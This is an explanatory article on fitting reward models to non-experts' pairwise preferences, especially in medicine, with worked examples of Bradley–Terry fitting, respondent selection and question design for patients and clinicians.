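# Learning reward models from the preferences of non-expert users in medicine and other high-stakes settings

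## What it means to learn a reward from non-experts' preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn a high numerical score. In medicine, researchers have applied it to treatments that clinicians adjust repeatedly as a patient's condition changes, such as the care of sepsis. In most clinical work so far, the researchers have written the scoring rule by hand. The alternative is to ask people repeatedly which of two courses of events is better, and to fit the rule to their answers. Those people may be patients, members of the public or clinicians, and few of them will know anything about machine learning.

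### The parts of the method

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions, such as one day of glucose readings and insulin doses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step also yields a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

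A *reward model* is a function that scores behaviour. It is fitted to people's judgements and replaces the handwritten reward. The judgements usually come from *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. That person is called the *respondent*, whatever their expertise.

Later work often traces the modern form of the method to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained agents to play video games and move simulated robots. Their system ran a loop:

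1. The agent acted in its simulated world and produced trajectories.
2. The system took pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from those trajectories and showed them to a respondent, who could pick either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusted its scores to predict the answers so far. It relied on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of choosing an option to the difference between the two rewards.
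4. The agent trained on the new scores, its behaviour changed, and fresh clips went to the respondent.

The respondent never sees or supplies a number, and does not see most of what the answers affect. People in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest by generalising from that feedback.

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, a limitation that is harmless in a video game but less so in a hospital. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit to the answers unchanged. A respondent who picks the less bad of two bad treatments therefore has no way to record that both were unacceptable.

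Medicine also breaks the loop, because an agent cannot try out doses on patients to generate new clips. Training is therefore offline, using only recorded data, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes. A test by Christiano and colleagues suggests a problem this may cause. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, while still letting the agent act freely. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and it received no later comparisons from which to learn the rest.

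### Why not write the reward by hand

The goals of care are hard to write as a formula. Death is an important outcome, but it is so rare that it gives the agent little information about most of its decisions. A reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early, and a reward for patients taking their medicine ignores whether the medicine helps. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which gives these examples, adds that combining several measures into one score means choosing weights, which involves judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for clinical use, warns that small changes in the weights can greatly change the policy.

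The numbers in a reward function can be arbitrary, as a 2009 simulation of chemotherapy shows. Its designers had to set four thresholds and eight scores covering tumour size, the patient's wellness and death, and they noticed that these choices strongly affected the results. They gave a patient's death a reward of −60, which Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) highlight as a striking example in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*. There is no basis in oncology for choosing −60 rather than −50 or −600, yet the size of this penalty relative to the reward for a smaller tumour determines how much risk of death the policy will accept.

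An agent could instead learn from what good clinicians do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded behaviour, and researchers have tried it on sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method needs good demonstrations and struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. The method also excludes most patients, who could not draw up a chemotherapy schedule but may be able to tell which of two courses of treatment was easier to live through.

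Non-experts can be asked to compare options or to score them. Christiano and colleagues write that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they observed this while running their experiments and published no measurement of it. They also used simulated answers to measure how well each kind of data trained an agent. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither kind was consistently better on the games. The case for comparisons is reasonable, but clips of simulated robots are weak evidence about how patients judge months of illness.

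Learning the reward still requires value judgements. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* states that preference learning "does not remove the normative choice". The judgements are instead made in deciding, among other things, who answers, what the two options show, and what happens when the answers conflict.

### From handwriting samples to language models

The statistics used to learn rewards from preferences date back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer shown the same pair of specimens twice may give different answers. It treats each impression as a draw from a bell curve around the specimen's usual value, so how often one specimen beats another gives the distance between them.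 In the simplest case, where every curve has the same width and the two impressions vary independently, a specimen that wins 84% of the time lies about 1.4 standard deviations above its rival, and one that wins half the time has the same value. The method needs inconsistent answers, because an observer who always gave the same answer would reveal the order of the specimens but not the distances between them.

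Thurstone extended the law from one observer to a group on the condition that the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. This condition is easy to violate. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) gives a small example from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their version of paired-comparison statistics in 1952. Two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs raised on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. The first diet won only one of its ten comparisons with the first judge, but seven with the second, more than any other diet. Across both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, so pooling the results makes the diets look similar in quality and hides the judges' disagreement.

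Two research groups independently brought comparisons into reinforcement learning in 2011. In a 2012 paper, one of them, Fürnkranz and colleagues, returned to the chemotherapy simulation and replaced the numerical reward with a simple rule for comparing treatment courses. The rule ranked a course in which the patient survived above one in which the patient died. If both patients survived, it ranked one course above the other only if that course was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. It treated all other pairs as incomparable. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the learned policy produced a lower death rate in 200 new ones than any fixed dose or a random one. This showed that an agent can learn treatment decisions without assigning a numerical value to death. It did not show that people can supply the comparisons, because the rule supplied all of them. The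 system also learned to rank doses directly, without fitting a reward model.

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who were unfamiliar with their algorithm and gave them one or two sentences describing each task. The contractors spent three to five seconds on each question, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per task. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of error-free simulated answers, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

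In that paper's best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result is not evidence about non-experts. They also made the comparisons for two of the standard robot tasks. The contractors' results come from single runs on tasks that already had a true score, so the results could be checked against it.

The method then spread to language models, where the prompt is the situation and the model's reply is the action. As of 2026, human preferences are one training signal among several. Others include feedback from other AI models, automatic checks for correct answers, and scoring by written rubric, which is the third category in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Liu and colleagues conclude that human preferences remain necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context. Clinical work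 has moved more slowly, partly because clinical preference labels are costly and hard to collect in quantity.

### Three kinds of respondent

The meaning of "non-expert" varies in this literature. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend preferences because they open reinforcement learning to non-expert users, but call the person who answers "the expert". Both uses make sense once the field of expertise is clear. Here, a non-expert user lacks training in machine learning, and often also in the field where the agent is used. A lay respondent has no professional training in that field.

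Patients and people who use medical devices are lay respondents, but they have their own experience, which no professional has. A person with a prosthetic hand knows which of two grips feels more comfortable. They can't judge from comfort which grip will wear out the motor, and other users may find the other grip more comfortable.

Members of the public are asked when a decision affects everyone, such as a policy for dividing scarce treatment between groups of patients. They may never have had the disease, but they pay for the system and live under its rules, so the question should be what they think is fair rather than what they would enjoy.

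Clinicians know the field, but they usually don't know that the reward model will apply their answers to patients not covered by the comparisons, and that training will then optimise for whatever behaviour scores highest. A doctor may pick the better of two poor options, trusting that any colleague would see both as poor, but the reward model lacks that shared understanding.

One person can belong to more than one of these groups. A nurse with diabetes can answer as a patient or as a professional, and the two answers may differ, so the question has to make clear which role to answer in.

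### Questions of value and questions of fact

A comparison can require a judgment of value, such as which side effect would be worse to live with, or a judgment of fact, such as which dose is less likely to cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A respondent may be an authority on one kind of judgment and not the other.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that people who label training data may be doing. They may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority of their own as representatives of a wider population. The contractors who compared robot clips were extending the designers' judgement, since the researchers had told them what to look for. A clinician who judges which dose is safer provides evidence. Members of the public who judge a rule for sharing out treatment exercise authority. Patients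 who compare side effects do both, because they report what an effect is like and also have a say over their own care. Coyne argues that the job should determine how a project collects, checks and combines answers, and that confusing the jobs leads to failures.

The chemotherapy simulation makes the difference concrete. In its first month, tumour size changes by 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5), and toxicity changes by 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5), all in arbitrary units. Take a patient who starts with a tumour of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5:

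| Monthly dose | Tumour after one month | Toxicity after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (extreme) | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 (medium) | 1.70 | 0.53 |

The simulation determines every number in the table, and a patient's opinion doesn't change any of them. Even the hazard of death at the end of that month is the same for both doses, because the model counts tumour and toxicity equally and the difference in dose changes them by equal and opposite amounts. But a patient could judge whether a smaller tumour is worth feeling that much sicker. The rule that Fürnkranz and colleagues used leaves the two outcomes incomparable, because each is better on one measure.

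If the question shows only the doses, the patient has to guess their outcomes before weighing them, and the recorded answer mixes the guess with the preference. Abdelkareem and colleagues make the related point that comparing single actions is demanding because the respondent must know the long-term outcome, whereas whole trajectories include their results. Showing patients the outcomes lets them answer from their own preferences without guessing. The information about outcomes then has to come from somewhere else, usually records or a predictive model, and if the prediction is wrong, a patient can give a sincere answer about an outcome that will not happen.

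The distinction between questions of fact and questions of value also determines what counts as an error. Patients can all agree on which dose is safer and still be mistaken, so qualified people can properly check and correct answers to questions of fact. Answers to questions of value also deserve correction when a patient presses the wrong button or misreads the options. But a clinician who overrules a patient's settled view of which side effect is worse is substituting one person's values for another's, rather than correcting an error. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports growing calls to design rewards with clinical experts from the earliest stages. That would help with the facts but leave open whose values the reward expresses.

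## Deciding whom to ask and what to show them

A project has to choose its respondents and write its questions at the same time. In most cases, who should answer a question depends on whether it is about facts or values. A question that mixes the two usually needs to be split before anyone answers it.

### Matching the question to the respondent

| Question | Who should answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
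| Would you rather live with a moderate hand tremor and a clear head, or with steady hands and occasional hallucinations? | A patient with Parkinson's disease | The patient will live with the result and may already know both symptoms |
| This patient with sepsis has already had three litres of fluid. Is another litre or a drug that raises blood pressure more likely to harm the lungs? | An intensive-care clinician | The answer depends on physiology and on experience of similar cases |
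| Two patients need the only available kidney. Should it go to the younger one or to the one with small children? | Members of the public | No medical fact settles it, and the rule will apply to everyone |
| Which of these two chemotherapy doses is less likely to cause a life-threatening infection? | Not a lay respondent | A lay respondent can only guess, and a wrong guess could injure someone |

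The chemotherapy question can be split so that the patient says how much extra risk of infection they would accept for a better chance of remission, and clinicians or hospital records provide the infection risk at each dose. Clinicians can also be wrong about the facts, so good records may be a better source than their opinions.

### Showing outcomes and hiding the treatments

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) separates clinicians' judgments about outcomes from estimates of how often each drug leads to them. Its example is Parkinson's disease, which doctors often treat first with either levodopa or a dopamine agonist. A clinician sees two outcome profiles, each listing the severity of 13 symptoms and complications such as tremor, poor sleep and hallucinations. The clinician also sees the patient's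 sex, age group and years since diagnosis, but not which drug led to which profile. The study uses records from a group of patients to estimate how often each drug leads to each profile.

The two parts combine into one number. Let w(a, b) be the probability that a clinician prefers profile a to profile b. For patients of type x, draw one outcome Y₁ from those expected under the agonist and one outcome Y₀, independently, from those expected under levodopa. The effect of treatment is then the average

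Ψ(x) = E[w(Y₁, Y₀)],

and the rule recommends the agonist when Ψ(x) is above one half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone on levodopa keeps a mild tremor and a clear head, while the agonist stops the tremor in everyone but leaves half of them confused. Clinicians prefer steady hands and a clear head to the tremor 90% of the time, and steady hands with confusion to the tremor 30% of the time. Then Ψ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which favours the agonist. A change in either the medical facts or the clinicians' values can reverse this recommendation. If the records show that 80% of older patients become confused, Ψ for them falls to 0.42, which favours levodopa. If clinicians instead prefer steady hands with confusion to the tremor only 5% of the time, Ψ for the first group falls to 0.475, which also favours levodopa.

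This separation prevents clinicians from favouring a familiar drug, because they do not know which drug is involved. It also lets researchers update the estimates with new trial results without asking more questions, and replace the first group of respondents with a second without reanalysing the records.

The estimates of each drug's effects are reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome, every type of patient had some chance of receiving either drug, and one patient's treatment did not affect another's outcome. To model preferences, the method assumes a single average clinician who always prefers one profile, and a short patient summary that contains everything that should affect the trade-off. Giordani and colleagues deliberately left ethnicity out of that summary. Ethnicity may help predict how well a drug works, but they argue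 that it should not affect whether tremor is judged preferable to cognitive impairment.

Ψ measures how often one treatment's outcome would be preferred to another's, but not how much worse the outcome is when it isn't preferred. This omission matters more when mistakes can kill. If a drug gives 90% of patients an outcome that clinicians prefer to the alternative 80% of the time, and kills the other 10%, Ψ is still 0.72. A project using Ψ would need a separate limit on serious harm.

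The design also has clinicians make value judgements, such as whether tremor is worse than confusion, that are mainly for patients to make. Giordani and colleagues write that clinical use should ideally draw on patients' preferences too. No person has answered the questions yet. The experiments used a simulated clinician and a partly synthetic group of 2,000 patients, so they don't show whether anyone can weigh two lists of 13 symptoms in a single judgement.

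### Describing options and risks to patients

Health researchers have long asked patients to compare outcomes, often in *discrete-choice experiments*. They describe each hypothetical treatment by a few attributes, such as weight lost, recovery time and risk of a serious complication. They vary the levels of these attributes across questions so that a statistical model can estimate how much each attribute matters to people. This model is usually closely related to the Bradley–Terry model.

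The weights show how much of one thing people will give up for another. Suppose each extra kilogram of weight loss adds 0.05 to a treatment's value, and each percentage point of complication risk subtracts 0.1. Ten more kilograms are worth 0.5, so the average respondent would accept up to five more percentage points of risk to lose them. These experiments cannot measure the importance of an attribute that the designers left out. This is a bigger problem for a reward model than for a survey, because training a policy may produce treatment courses the designers didn't anticipate.

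The wording of a risk can change how people answer. They tend to respond differently to "90% survive" and "10% die", which describe the same result, and "doubles the risk" sounds alarming even when the risk rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. A careful question gives the number of people who benefit and the number who are harmed under each option, all out of the same total.

Researchers also need to check that respondents understood the task. A standard check is a question in which one option is better in every respect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed online participants a car driving normally beside one crashing into a guardrail, among other checks, and 146 of 259 participants passed. Dropping those who fail improves the data, but in medicine it could also exclude people who read poorly, are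 in pain or are answering in a second language, whom the policy would still be used to treat. Rewriting the question and asking again takes longer but excludes fewer of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on collecting evidence of patients' preferences for medical devices. The current version, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (March 30, 2026), replaces the guidance of August 2016. It is not binding, and companies choose whether to submit this evidence. David Gebben, an FDA health economist, explains in a talk of the same title that patient preference information is still defined as an assessment of the "relative desirability or acceptability to patients of specified alternatives" or of outcomes that differ between treatments. The guidance still calls for patient-friendly descriptions and balanced choices.

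The main change is that the new version covers the whole life of a product, while the 2016 version concentrated on weighing benefits against risks when a company applied to sell a device, as FDA did with a 2015 preference study on obesity devices. Gebben gives the example of using best–worst scaling, in which patients pick the most and least important items from a list, to choose what a clinical trial should measure. The same exercise could help choose the attributes for a reward model's questions. A separate international document, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, covers drugs and biological products. FDA issued it as a draft in February 2026.

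These documents are about evidence that human reviewers weigh alongside clinical data. When a policy is trained on a reward model, no reviewer does this for each decision, so a badly described risk can affect every dose the policy chooses.

### When respondents cannot decide

Some people do not want to choose between the options. Reward-learning methods commonly count "no preference" as half a vote for each option, and researchers often discard "can't tell" answers. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested both conventions with 15 questions about which hypothetical patient should receive a kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

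In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. The other group could also choose a coin flip, and 275 of its 930 answers did. The more popular patient's share in that group is 89% if those answers are discarded and 77% if they are split evenly, and both figures differ significantly from the first group's 83%. For the two groups to match, about 70% of the coin flips would have to be counted for the more popular patient. This suggests that many people who chose the coin flip leaned toward one patient but did not want to act on that preference.

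In one comparison, two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. Respondents who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin instead did so. A reward model trained on the forced choices would learn to strongly favor a patient who has one fewer drink a week, even though most respondents would rather not decide on that basis.

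McElfresh and colleagues used a larger survey to look for the reasons. They gave each person 40 comparisons and fitted several models to the answers of the 106 who had flipped the coin at least once. The best model was one in which people flip when the patients seem nearly equal for 29 of them, and one in which people flip when both patients seem deserving for 22. For another 30, it was a neural network, which doesn't explain why they flipped. Each model had only 20 answers per person to learn from, so the match between individuals and models is tentative, but no single meaning of indecision fitted everyone.

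It therefore makes sense to offer several ways of not choosing, such as "about equal", "both unacceptable", "I don't have enough information" and "someone else should decide". Each should be handled differently. For example, "both unacceptable" points to a safety limit, while "I don't have enough information" means that the question needs rewriting.

### Ratings, curves and conversations

A rating, such as a score from 0 to 10 for a week of symptoms, can show that both options were bad. But two people may give different scores to the same week, and a respondent may start to use the scale differently during a long session. A project can keep the comparison and also ask respondents how strong their preference is or how confident they are, as Dandekar and colleagues did.

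In continuous scoring, also called reward sketching, the respondent draws a curve alongside a recording, raising it when things are going well and lowering it when they are not. This gives a score for every moment, so a patient can mark the minute when a tremor became hard to bear. The method suits experiences that people notice as they happen, but it cannot capture harm that appears later, such as slow kidney damage.

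All these formats assume that respondents already know what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for people who are still working that out. It is called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, and uses a language model to hold a conversation:

1. The user names a value, such as respect, and sees a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour. For each one, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
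2. The language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the sample message guesses that the user cares whether an agent stays in its own orchard, then asks about picking up litter and stealing apples.
3. The user accepts or rejects the suggestions and can judge the first examples again.
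4. The system finds an example it is unsure how to classify and asks about that one. If it gives "respectful" a probability of 0.55 and "disrespectful" 0.45, its uncertainty is 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9.
5. The language model then serves as the reward model. It reads the whole conversation and labels new behaviour as respectful or not.

In the first test, 21 people at a Canadian university, most of them unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, judged agents in a simple apple-picking game. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes and covered four examples each. The resulting reward models reached 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Models that used explained examples without the reflective conversation reached 59%, as did small neural networks each trained on one person's 30 labels. A single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing.

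The second test had nine participants and used dilemmas for self-driving cars, on which people agreed more. The conversation again beat the version without reflection, 65% to 53%, but ordinary networks trained on 30 labels per person reached 79%. Conversation seems most useful when people disagree and can answer only a few questions.

These accuracies are too low for a treatment policy, though the system used language models that are now several generations old. The comparison also leaves the role of reflection unclear. The conversation gave the reward model more text, and participants labelled the test examples afterwards, so the suggestions may have influenced the answers the model had to predict.

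### Instructing respondents

Another approach is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model's assumptions. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward in each clip, but they may instead judge how good the decisions were. Researchers measure this by *regret*, the amount by which each decision fell short of the best one available.

Models based on total reward and on regret can make very different predictions. For example, a vehicle in a game might lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching a goal ten moves away. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins, for a total of −3. If people compare totals, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, that they choose A. But A leaves the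 vehicle 13 moves from the goal and B leaves it seven, so the best possible final score is 36 after A and 40 after B. A therefore has a regret of 4 and B has none, and a model based on regret gives only a 2% probability that they choose A.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a game with these scoring rules. They taught all participants the rules, then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a group steered towards one of the two ways of judging.

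| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards total reward | Answers moved towards decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

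Showing people the figures is impossible in practice because calculating them requires the reward that the project is trying to learn. Training people is feasible but tiring. Those who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may explain why their answers did not change. Their answers also had less room to change, because untrained people already judged more by decision quality than by total reward. This is a problem for the many systems that assume people judge by total reward.

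The wording experiment compared "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up game with random events, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted answers towards another. New wording therefore needs testing before use.

Closer agreement with the model usually led to a better learned reward, but not always. People trained to compare totals did so, but the reward learned from their answers produced worse behaviour than the reward learned from the control group's answers. The groups in the training and wording experiments were also very small.

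A serious objection to such steering is that it may change what people want, not only how they report it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to leave the underlying reward unchanged, and the scoring rules in their game gave everyone the same one, but patients have no such rules. The interviews by Blair and colleagues show that prompts can change people's views themselves: five of the 21 people in the apple-picking test reconsidered what they meant by respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit because people in unfamiliar situations often form preferences only when asked to.

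That defence works better for giving patients facts or asking for their reasons than for teaching them a formula. The first two let patients decide how to weigh what they know, while a formula decides for them. Teaching a formula is reasonable with hired contractors, whose job is to apply the designers' standard, but hard to justify with patients, because the project is meant to learn their own standard. Even a small change of wording can change what a question measures. "Which course of treatment do you prefer?" elicits the patient's values, while "Which course reflects better decision-making?" elicits a judgement of the doctor.

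### What respondents believe about the agent

Respondents may also misjudge what the agent can do. Someone might prefer a road along a cliff because it is the better route for a perfect driver, even though the car they are training swerves too much to follow it safely.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect answers. They showed some people a video of a self-driving car behaving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The final analysis had 46 people per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving did. The difference was small but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people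 who saw no video, so the study does not show which way people lean without prompting.

In a simulation, artificial respondents' beliefs about an agent's error rate affected how well the agent performed in a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −8.5 on average if the respondents assumed it was flawless and −7.4 if they knew its true error rate. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, it scored higher with respondents who assumed it was flawless (3.1) than with those who knew its error rate (1.5).

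Dandekar and colleagues recommend either telling respondents about the agent's known limits or collecting answers in rounds and showing the agent's latest behaviour before each round. A patient choosing between tight and loose control of blood sugar with an insulin pump should therefore see how often each would lead to dangerous lows with that pump, including its errors. Before anyone has used the new policy, those figures are estimates from old records, and the patient should see how uncertain they are.

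## Fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons

Each comparison records only which option the person chose. The usual way to fit a reward model to these choices is to assume a formula for how people choose, then find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

### From rewards to choice probabilities

A trajectory A consists of T steps. At step t the patient is in situation sₜ, the agent takes action aₜ, and the reward model scores the step as r(sₜ, aₜ). The total reward of the trajectory, which researchers call its *return*, is

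R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T).

Suppose a respondent senses the totals of A and B with independent random errors, e_A and e_B, and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. They choose A when R(A) + e_A is larger than R(B) + e_B. The chance of A is therefore the chance that e_B − e_A is smaller than R(A) − R(B). Thurstone drew the errors from bell curves. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that errors from a slightly lopsided curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, lead to a simpler formula:

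P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to trajectories. Equal totals give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

### The loss and its gradient

Let yᵢ be 1 if the respondent chose the first option in comparison i and 0 if they chose the second, and let Pᵢ be the model's probability for the first option. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives the *cross-entropy loss*, which training makes as small as possible:

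L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)].

An answer adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance, 0.69 if 50%, and 2.30 if 10%. Surprising answers therefore have the most influence on the fit.

In the simplest reward model, R(A) = w · f(A), where f(A) is a list of measured features of the trajectory and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Write dᵢ for the first option's features minus the second's. Since the derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the gradient of the loss is

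∂L/∂w = −Σᵢ (yᵢ − Pᵢ) dᵢ.

Training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, so each answer changes w by η(yᵢ − Pᵢ)dᵢ, where η is the step size. The change is larger when the model gave the answer a low probability and when the options' features differed more. Liu and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between features, so standard statistical software can fit the model. The same rule applies to a neural network, with dᵢ replaced by the gradient of R(Aᵢ) − R(Bᵢ) with respect to the network's parameters.

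### One answer about two days of glucose readings

A patient with diabetes might compare two days. On day A, their glucose was in the healthy range for 18 hours, but they had two episodes of low glucose. On day B, it was in range for 15 hours, with no episodes. The reward model starts with a weight of 0.4 for each hour in range and −1.0 for each episode, so day A scores 18 × 0.4 − 2 × 1.0 = 5.2 and day B scores 15 × 0.4 = 6.0. The model's predicted probability that the patient prefers day A is σ(5.2 − 6.0) = σ(−0.8), or 31%.

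The patient picks A. The days differ by three hours and two episodes, so d = (3, 2), and the surprise is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on hours rises by 0.1 × 0.69 × 3 = 0.21 and the weight on episodes by 0.1 × 0.69 × 2 = 0.14.

| | Before the answer | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per hour in range | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Weight per low episode | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| Score of day A | 5.2 | 9.2 |
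| Score of day B | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Chance of choosing A | 31% | 52% |

After this one answer, the agent would give up only about 1.4 hours in range (0.86/0.61) to avoid a dangerous low, down from 2.5 hours (1.0/0.4). A severe low can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, and the patient may not have had this trade in mind. They may have slept through both lows, had a headache on day B, or pressed the wrong button. Whatever the reason for the answer, the gradient update raises the weight of everything that day A had more of, including the lows.

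Repeating the step on this one answer makes things worse. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two days' scores grows, and it never reaches a minimum. After about 230 steps the weight on episodes becomes positive, and the model starts to reward low glucose. More answers would normally prevent this, as would a penalty on large weights (*regularisation*). In a medical project the designers can also require the weight on dangerous lows to stay below some negative value. Whether severe lows are harmful is a question of fact, and a patient's choice between two days is poor evidence about it.

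### Linear models, Gaussian processes and neural networks

Three families of functions are commonly used for the reward in the formulas above. The choice among them depends mostly on how many answers a project can collect and whether someone has to check the result.

| Family | Rough number of answers | Can a clinician inspect it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a Bayesian posterior | Tens | Yes, one weight at a time | Misses features and curves that the designers left out |
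| Gaussian process | Tens to hundreds | Partly, by plotting it against one or two features | Struggles when there are many features |
| Neural network | Hundreds to millions | Hardly | May score unfamiliar behaviour arbitrarily |

A linear model suits small datasets because it has few weights to learn. With so few answers, many different weights fit almost equally well, and a Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to each set. It starts with a *prior*, the probability of each set of weights before any answers are collected, and multiplies it by the probability of the answers under those weights. Rescaling the product gives the *posterior*. Suppose the weights before and after the glucose answer, (0.40, −1.00) and (0.61, −0.86), were the only two candidates and equally likely at first. They gave the patient's choice probabilities of 0.31 and 0.52, so the more cautious weights have a posterior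 probability of 0.31/(0.31 + 0.52), or 37%. The posterior therefore still includes the weights that the gradient step discarded after one answer, and a project team can take them into account when deciding how much risk to allow.

Doctors already use an inspectable linear score for glucose, the glycemia risk index. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, 330 clinicians ranked two-week glucose recordings from 225 adults who took insulin, and researchers used regression to predict the rankings from standard measurements. *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness* gives the formula:

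3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high),

where each term is the percentage of time spent at that level. One percent of a day is about 14 minutes. Anyone can see that 14 more minutes a day of very low glucose add 3.0 to the risk score, while the same time at very high glucose adds 1.6. A reader can also see what is missing, such as any distinction between lows during the day and lows at night. The weights describe the judgement of clinicians experienced with these recordings. They were not fitted to medical outcomes or to patients' preferences.

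A linear reward model can't represent a preference for intermediate values of a feature. If the feature is average glucose, for example, the model must score either higher or lower readings as always better. The two-day example avoids this problem only because its designers chose "hours in the healthy range" as a feature, which already specifies which readings are healthy.

A *Gaussian process* can learn such a curve from the answers. It puts a prior directly on reward functions, under which similar trajectories tend to have similar rewards. A common choice sets the correlation between two rewards to exp(−D²/2ℓ²), where D is the distance between the trajectories' features and ℓ is a length that the designers choose or estimate. The correlation is 0.61 when the trajectories are a distance ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. The model's predictions therefore return to the prior, with high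 uncertainty, for trajectories far from any that the respondent has judged.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) tested this with people who taught a robot to play a form of mini golf. A linear reward could never rank a middle target highest in this game. Each model learned from 15 questions, according to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which reports the same experiment. When the system chose informative questions for both models, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of new answers and the linear model 62%. Users also rated the Gaussian process's shots higher, at 6.9 on average against 3.4 for the linear model's. But a Gaussian process trained on random questions predicted only 62% of answers, so its advantage in prediction depended on informative questions.

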